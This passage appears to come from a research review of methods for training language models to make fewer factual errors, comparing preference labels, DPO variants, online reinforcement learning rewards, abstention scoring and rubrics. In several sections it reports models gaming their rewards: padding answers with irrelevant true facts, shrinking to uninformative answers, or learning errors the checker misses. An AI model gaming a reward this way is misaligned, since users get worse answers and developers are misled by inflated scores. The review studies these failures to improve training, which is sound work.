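But the experiment used simulated raters, whose labels came from existing datasets that the researchers had altered. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the 20% to 25% that it disagreed with, on the grounds that these were mostly rater mistakes. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout. This favours the method because the labels are, by design, ones a reward model can learn, and because the simulated raters never depart from them. Real raters would be judging the most difficult pairs, where they are least likely to agree, so the savings with real people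 could be a good deal smaller.

A more basic problem for factual accuracy is that the method looks for unusual labels, so it misses mistakes that most labels share. In the vitamin C example, suppose the AI usually prefers warm, detailed answers and doesn't check doses. The label that ranks the warm answer with the wrong dose first then fits the pattern and gets a large positive gap, so nobody reviews it. A correct label favouring the curt answer looks suspicious, and the method might even reverse it.

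A version for facts would have to start from claim-level labels and use a sign of doubt that depends on evidence. For example, a developer could have two AI models label the claims, as Dentan and colleagues did, and send people the answers on which the models disagree. People could also check a random sample of the other answers to catch errors that both models make.

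## Does training on factuality labels reduce factual errors?

Training on factuality labels usually reduces factual errors, at least in the small models that researchers have tested. Tian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on labels supplied entirely by software, and the share of facts in its biographies that people judged wrong fell from 42% to 15%. Most later experiments also used AI labels, and most relied on AI to measure the result.

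A lower error rate isn't always an improvement. The model may have learned which of its claims are doubtful, but it may also have learned to say less, make vaguer claims, or add true facts the user didn't ask for.

### Answers that come with evidence

Early projects used human labellers and tried to make facts easier for them to check. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and collected references for its answers, so that raters could check the answers against them. Contractors showed the model how to do the task and then chose between its answers. People preferred the trained model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

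The references made the labels better informed, but they were still preference labels, so the win rates don't measure how many false claims the answers contained.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) presents GopherCite, a DeepMind system that wrote an answer and a supporting quotation together. After a special syntax marked the start of the quotation, the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in a retrieved document, so the system could choose a misleading quotation but couldn't invent one. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

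The quotation meant the rater didn't have to search for evidence, but the system chose the passage. A quotation alone doesn't show the rater whether the rest of the page adds an important condition or whether better sources disagree. For example, GopherCite could have credited Gerhard Fischer with inventing the metal detector and quoted one of the many pages that credit him, and a careful rater would have marked the claim as supported.

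### Preference pairs without raters

Tian and colleagues removed the raters altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. There were ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions.
2. FActScore rates each answer against Wikipedia.
3. A program pairs up all the answers to a prompt and marks the one with the higher score as preferred, dropping ties. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the biographies yield up to 13,320 pairs.
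4. The model trains on the pairs with DPO.

The researchers also tried factuality scores that need no sources. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A Llama model answered the question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary and the score should be low, but a mistake it has learned well still gets a high score.

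The table shows how many supported and unsupported claims the automatic checker found per answer about people and conditions not in the training data. All four models are versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | Biographies: supported / unsupported | Medical answers: supported / unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before factuality training | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained on human preferences | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
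| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Pairs scored by consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Training on the Wikipedia-scored pairs reduced the model's errors and increased its supported claims, so it hadn't just become more cautious. Llama 2 Chat wrote slightly fuller biographies than the trained model but made three times as many errors.

FActScore had both chosen the training pairs and measured the improvement, so the model might have learned to please FActScore. To find out, Tian and colleagues paid people $16 to $18 an hour to check answers from the older Llama 1 version against Wikipedia:

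| Share of facts that were right | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, according to people | 58% | 85% |
| Biographies, according to FActScore | 67% | 92% |
| Medical answers, according to people | 66% | 84% |
| Medical answers, according to FActScore | 53% | 81% |

For biographies, people and software found almost the same gain. For medical answers, people found a gain of 18 points and FActScore one of 27. The improvement was real, but in the specialist subject the software exaggerated it by half. (The people weren't doctors.)

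Chatbot developers already train on human preferences, so they would care more about the results for Llama 2 Chat, which had also been trained that way. When Tian and colleagues added factuality training to it, unsupported claims fell only from 25% to 17% in biographies and from 36% to 32% in medical answers. GPT-4 also judged the Llama 1 model less conversational after factuality training in 31 of 40 samples.

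### Better answers can be worse training data

The results in *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) suggest that training a model on correct answers written by experts could increase its factual errors.

One experiment started with a Llama 2 model whose biographies had a FActScore of 39.1%, or 55.4% when the model was given retrieved passages. Training the model to prefer biographies written with passages over those written without them lowered its score to 23.5% and raised the number of errors per biography from 22 to 35. The score rose from 39.1% to 41.6% when both biographies in each pair were written without passages and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred.

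Lin and colleagues think this happened because the better biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned. A little extra training could teach it to write as if it had learned them, but there were thousands of these facts, too many for it to learn that way.

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with a newer Llama model and a different test. When the preferred answers came from a model that could read a reference document, training lowered the share of correct sentences from 49% to 39%. Training on pairs made from the model's unaided answers raised it to 78%.

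Neither experiment used expert-written answers for this comparison, but an expert's answer would probably contain even more facts that a small model doesn't know. Experts therefore seem more useful for judging the model's own answers than for writing better ones. Their labels can teach the model which of its claims to drop, but the model needs a search engine for facts it never learned.

Lin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model for general chat. For questions that called for facts, they replaced human-written example answers with the model's own and added preference pairs based on factuality. The model scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than one given standard training, and it followed instructions about as well.

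### Training on the wrong sentence only

Gu and colleagues also stopped DPO from rewarding false sentences in the preferred answer and penalising true ones in the rejected answer, by leaving both out of the calculation. Their loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B is

loss = −log sigmoid( β·Σ log[π(s)/π₀(s)] over true sentences s in A − β·Σ log[π(s)/π₀(s)] over false sentences s in B )

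where π(s) is the probability of a sentence given the text before it. In the vitamin C example, the curt answer is now the preferred one, and all of it becomes more likely. In the warm answer, only the sentence with the 400 mg dose becomes less likely. The model has no reason to stop mentioning strawberries.

The 78% above comes from this method, on 177 questions about topics that weren't in the training data. Ordinary DPO with the same kind of pairs reached 68%, so ignoring the misleading sentences seems to help. But the AI that judged these sentences had also labelled the training data. On the same test, FActScore rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. The two scales differ because FActScore counts individual claims rather than sentences, but with a gain of 28 points on one and 6 on the other, there is a lot of doubt about the size of the improvement.

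On biographies, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Errors per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same Llama model, scored 38.0% and kept more of the correct facts (15.9).

Sentence labels are expensive if people have to supply them. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, needed only one yes-or-no label per answer, which a developer could add to an existing preference dataset. Their method, F-DPO, makes two changes:

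- If the preferred answer contains a factual error and the rejected one doesn't, the method swaps them. In their example, the bare answer "Canberra" takes the place of a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital.
- Pairs with one factual and one faulty answer get extra weight through a margin λ.

The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid( β·(m − λ·d) )

m = log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

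where d is 1 if only the rejected answer is faulty, and 0 otherwise. With d at 0 this is ordinary DPO. With d at 1 and λ at 100, the value used in the main experiments, the model has to favour the factual answer far more strongly before the loss becomes small, so training keeps pushing on these pairs long after DPO would have eased off.

GPT-4o mini labelled the data and scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10. An answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the hallucination rate was 42.4% at the start, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. Swapping labels alone, which corrects the raters' mistakes, did little better than ordinary DPO, at 28.0%. Using only the margin, which gives factual differences more weight, brought the rate down to 15.0%, so the margin evidently mattered more.

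Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models tested, which fits the earlier evidence that preference labels can reward errors. F-DPO lowered the rate below its starting level in six models, but in Gemma-2-2B it rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

As with Mask-DPO, the same AI labelled the training data and graded the results, though Chaduvula and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human scores on a sample. They also tested their largest model on 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. It chose the right answer 58.5% of the time, up from 50.0%, while the version trained with ordinary DPO fell to 47.2%. This gain is smaller than the gains graded by AI, but more trustworthy because multiple-choice questions don't need an AI judge.

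### Rewarding facts while the model learns

DPO usually works from a fixed set of pairs, so its labels describe the mistakes that the model made before training. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout, and an AI fact-checker scores them as they appear. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to one question and computes

advantage of an answer = its reward − the group's average reward

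Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards in the group.)

Since the checker has to keep up with the model, speed matters. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper first released in 2025, cut VeriScore's checking time from two minutes per answer to under five seconds, mainly by running its steps in parallel. Their reward is

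R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is nearly the share of claims that are supported. The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if an AI judge finds the answer better than the starting model's and 0 if not. W is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with different weights. The figures are averages over six test sets of questions that need long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

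| What the reward included | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the old answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | (50%) |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
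| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The "support and detail" version did clearly best on the factual measures, but GPT-4o judged its answers the worst because the model had filled them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

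Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose "support and relevance" as their main model, so their headline result doesn't include the detail term. DPO on the same checker's scores reached 67.8% support, almost the same as the online method, but GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers only 37.8% of the time. Online training mostly made the answers better at about the same level of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge the lack of human fact-checking as a limitation.

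### Nine out of ten, or two out of two

Suppose a model writes two answers to one question. The long answer makes ten relevant claims, of which nine are true. The short one makes two, both true. Suppose also that the checker labels every claim correctly, and that an answer needs ten supported claims for full recall. The rewards are then:

| Reward | Long answer (9 of 10) | Short answer (2 of 2) |
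| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision, F/T | 0.90 | **1.00** |
| Precision with recall (F1) | **0.90** | 0.33 |
| Smoothed precision, F/(T + 1) | **0.82** | 0.67 |
| Binary: 1 if there are no errors, otherwise 0 | 0 | **1** |

The binary reward has precision's bias towards short answers in an extreme form. The extra 1 in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' first term prevents division by zero and, as a side effect, penalises very short answers. The penalty is small, since a short answer with five true claims and no errors would still score 0.83 and win.

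Padding also raises precision. If the long answer adds ten true but irrelevant claims, its precision rises from 0.90 to 0.95, although it still contains the same error and is now a worse answer. Measuring recall wouldn't prevent this either, because recall counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant.

Given the table, a binary reward looks like a bad idea. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with two claims would be free of errors 90% of the time, one with ten claims 60%, and one with 30 only 21%. Yet Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, got their best results this way. Their checker retrieves passages from web pages saved for each question and reads the whole answer against them:

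r = 1 if it finds no contradiction, and r = 0 otherwise

They compared this with other kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. They tested long answers on two test sets, one of which was about biographies, and short answers on two sets of factual questions.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
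| DPO, pairs scored by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online, general quality score from an AI judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the AI judge's score by just 0.1 on a 10-point scale, so training a model on that score does little to reward factual accuracy.

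With the binary reward, the biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so almost everything the model dropped was wrong. The VeriScore version reduced errors nearly as much in long answers but lost a lot of chat quality. That reward, as described, seems to lack a relevance term, and experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues show the effect of omitting one.

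The penalty for drifting away from the starting model kept the binary version from collapsing into two-claim answers. When the researchers weakened it, the model started writing very short, uninformative answers. So a model can still game the binary reward, and a developer has to find a penalty that is strong enough to preserve detail but weak enough for training to remove errors.

The reward also misses false claims that none of the saved pages mention, because it penalizes only contradictions. The comparison can't reveal this gap. Invented details about obscure people or rare drug interactions are the most likely to go unpenalized.

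### What "I don't know" should earn

The binary reward gives the full 1 to an answer of "I don't know" because it contradicts nothing. A model optimized only for this reward would never answer a hard question. In practice, the drift penalty again limited the effect. After training, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about less well-known subjects, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt forced it to guess, it did as well as before, so training hadn't erased any of its knowledge.

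Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give an abstention a value of its own:

r = +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for a wrong answer

If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average. That is above 0 only if p is more than 50%, so the model does best by answering when it is more likely right than wrong. The threshold is adjustable. If a wrong answer costs c, answering pays when

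p > c / (1 + c)

With a cost of 9, the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure, which might suit questions about drug doses.

Wei and colleagues compared this with a reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents to read, and questions from the CRAG benchmark. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

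| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstention counts as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention counts as 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When abstentions counted as errors, the model learned to always guess. The three-valued reward lowered the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20. Results were similar across four test sets without retrieved documents, where wrong answers fell from 53% to 21% on average and correct answers stayed at about 31%.

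All these questions have a short reference answer, so the labels were about as reliable as factuality labels can be. A long medical answer is harder to reward this way because the model may have only half of the information it needs, and the useful response is to give that half and acknowledge that the rest is missing.

### Deciding in advance what an answer needs

A reward can discourage both silence and padding if it specifies which information matters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave every question a rubric, a list of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model each drafted one, and a third model merged the two. Coverage, C, is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer. Once all of those are there, optional points can add up to 0.2. The full reward is

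R = 0.5·G + 0.4·C + 0.1·W

where G is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported sentence in the answer and 0 otherwise, and W is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| G only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| C only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
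| Full reward | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding the model only for factual support nearly doubled the share of answers without unsupported claims, but the answers left out much of what people needed to know. The model's win rate in creative writing also fell from 21% to 11%, whereas with the full reward it rose to 29%. Results for a second model were similar.

Wang and colleagues call their combination soft, but an answer with one unsupported sentence can earn at most 0.5, and an answer with none earns at least 0.5. The two-claim answer in the earlier example would therefore still beat the ten-claim one, even if it covered only one of five required points. The rubric matters more when the answers being compared all have errors or all have none. About four in five of the starting model's answers had an error, so coverage of the required points must often have decided which answer won early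 in training. That would explain why the full reward removed so few errors.

Rubrics could also be a good use of experts' time. A doctor only has to correct the list of points for a question once, and the list then works for every answer from any model, as with the checklists that medical professionals corrected for Geng and colleagues. So far, only AI models have worked on the rubrics in this experiment.

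*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule, rewarding good writing only if its AI detector finds nothing unsupported. With Qwen3-4B, the share of faulty answers to questions about supplied documents fell from 3.3% to 1.0%, and creative writing improved. But the same detector was used to set the rewards and to measure the share of faulty answers. On a separate test with human labels, it missed 28% of the faulty answers. Training against such a detector could steer a model towards the errors the detector misses, and the reported rate would still fall.

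Luo and colleagues train a model to label the steps in its reasoning, the text it writes before answering, as reliable or unreliable. To create the training data, VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and a program assigns the label. GPT-5 then revises the final answer so that it depends only on reliable steps. The model learns to imitate both the labels and the revised answers, so it can still consider a doubtful fact without passing it on to the user. Qwen3-8B's combined score for precision and recall rose from 65.6% to 69.1%, and to 70.6% after further training with a stronger model as teacher.

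They also tried the VeriScore and binary rewards on the same model and found no real change (65.2% and 65.8%). The rerun probably failed to reproduce the original effect, perhaps because of different training questions or settings, so it doesn't show that these rewards only trade errors for omissions. In the original results for the binary reward, biographies kept almost all their correct claims and lost three quarters of their wrong ones. That sharply raises precision and leaves recall almost unchanged, so the combined score has to rise. In Luo and colleagues' version, the score for biographies hardly moved, from 39.9% to 40.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the combined score by more than six points. How well these methods work depends a lot on the model and the set-up, and independent replications would be more useful now than another reward formula.

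### Would experts' labels train a better model?

None of these experiments compares copies of the same model trained separately on expert labels, AI-assisted human labels, and AI labels alone. That comparison would show most directly whether expert labels are worth their price.

One reason to expect AI labels to work fairly well is that training on pairs requires only that the better answer usually gets the higher score, and random mistakes about single claims partly cancel within an answer. If one answer has 24 true claims out of 30 and another has 18 out of 30, a checker that judges 85% of claims correctly, with its mistakes falling at random, will rank the two answers correctly about 95% of the time, excluding ties. With ten claims per answer and the same proportions of true claims, it will rank them correctly about 86% of the time.

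Systematic mistakes don't average out, whether they come from an AI checker or from hurried raters. If the checker tends to accept plausible falsehoods, the model learns to produce them. Expert labels should help most with this kind of error. To detect it, a comparison would have to use gold labels from other specialists, since an AI judge might make the same mistake.

Human labels would cost far less for biographies than for medical answers. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, so labeling all 2,960 biographies that Tian and colleagues trained on would cost about $12,000 at that rate. Tian and colleagues' medical set has 5,400 answers with about 17 claims each. Having one doctor judge each claim would cost about $1.2 million, at six minutes per claim and $130 an hour.
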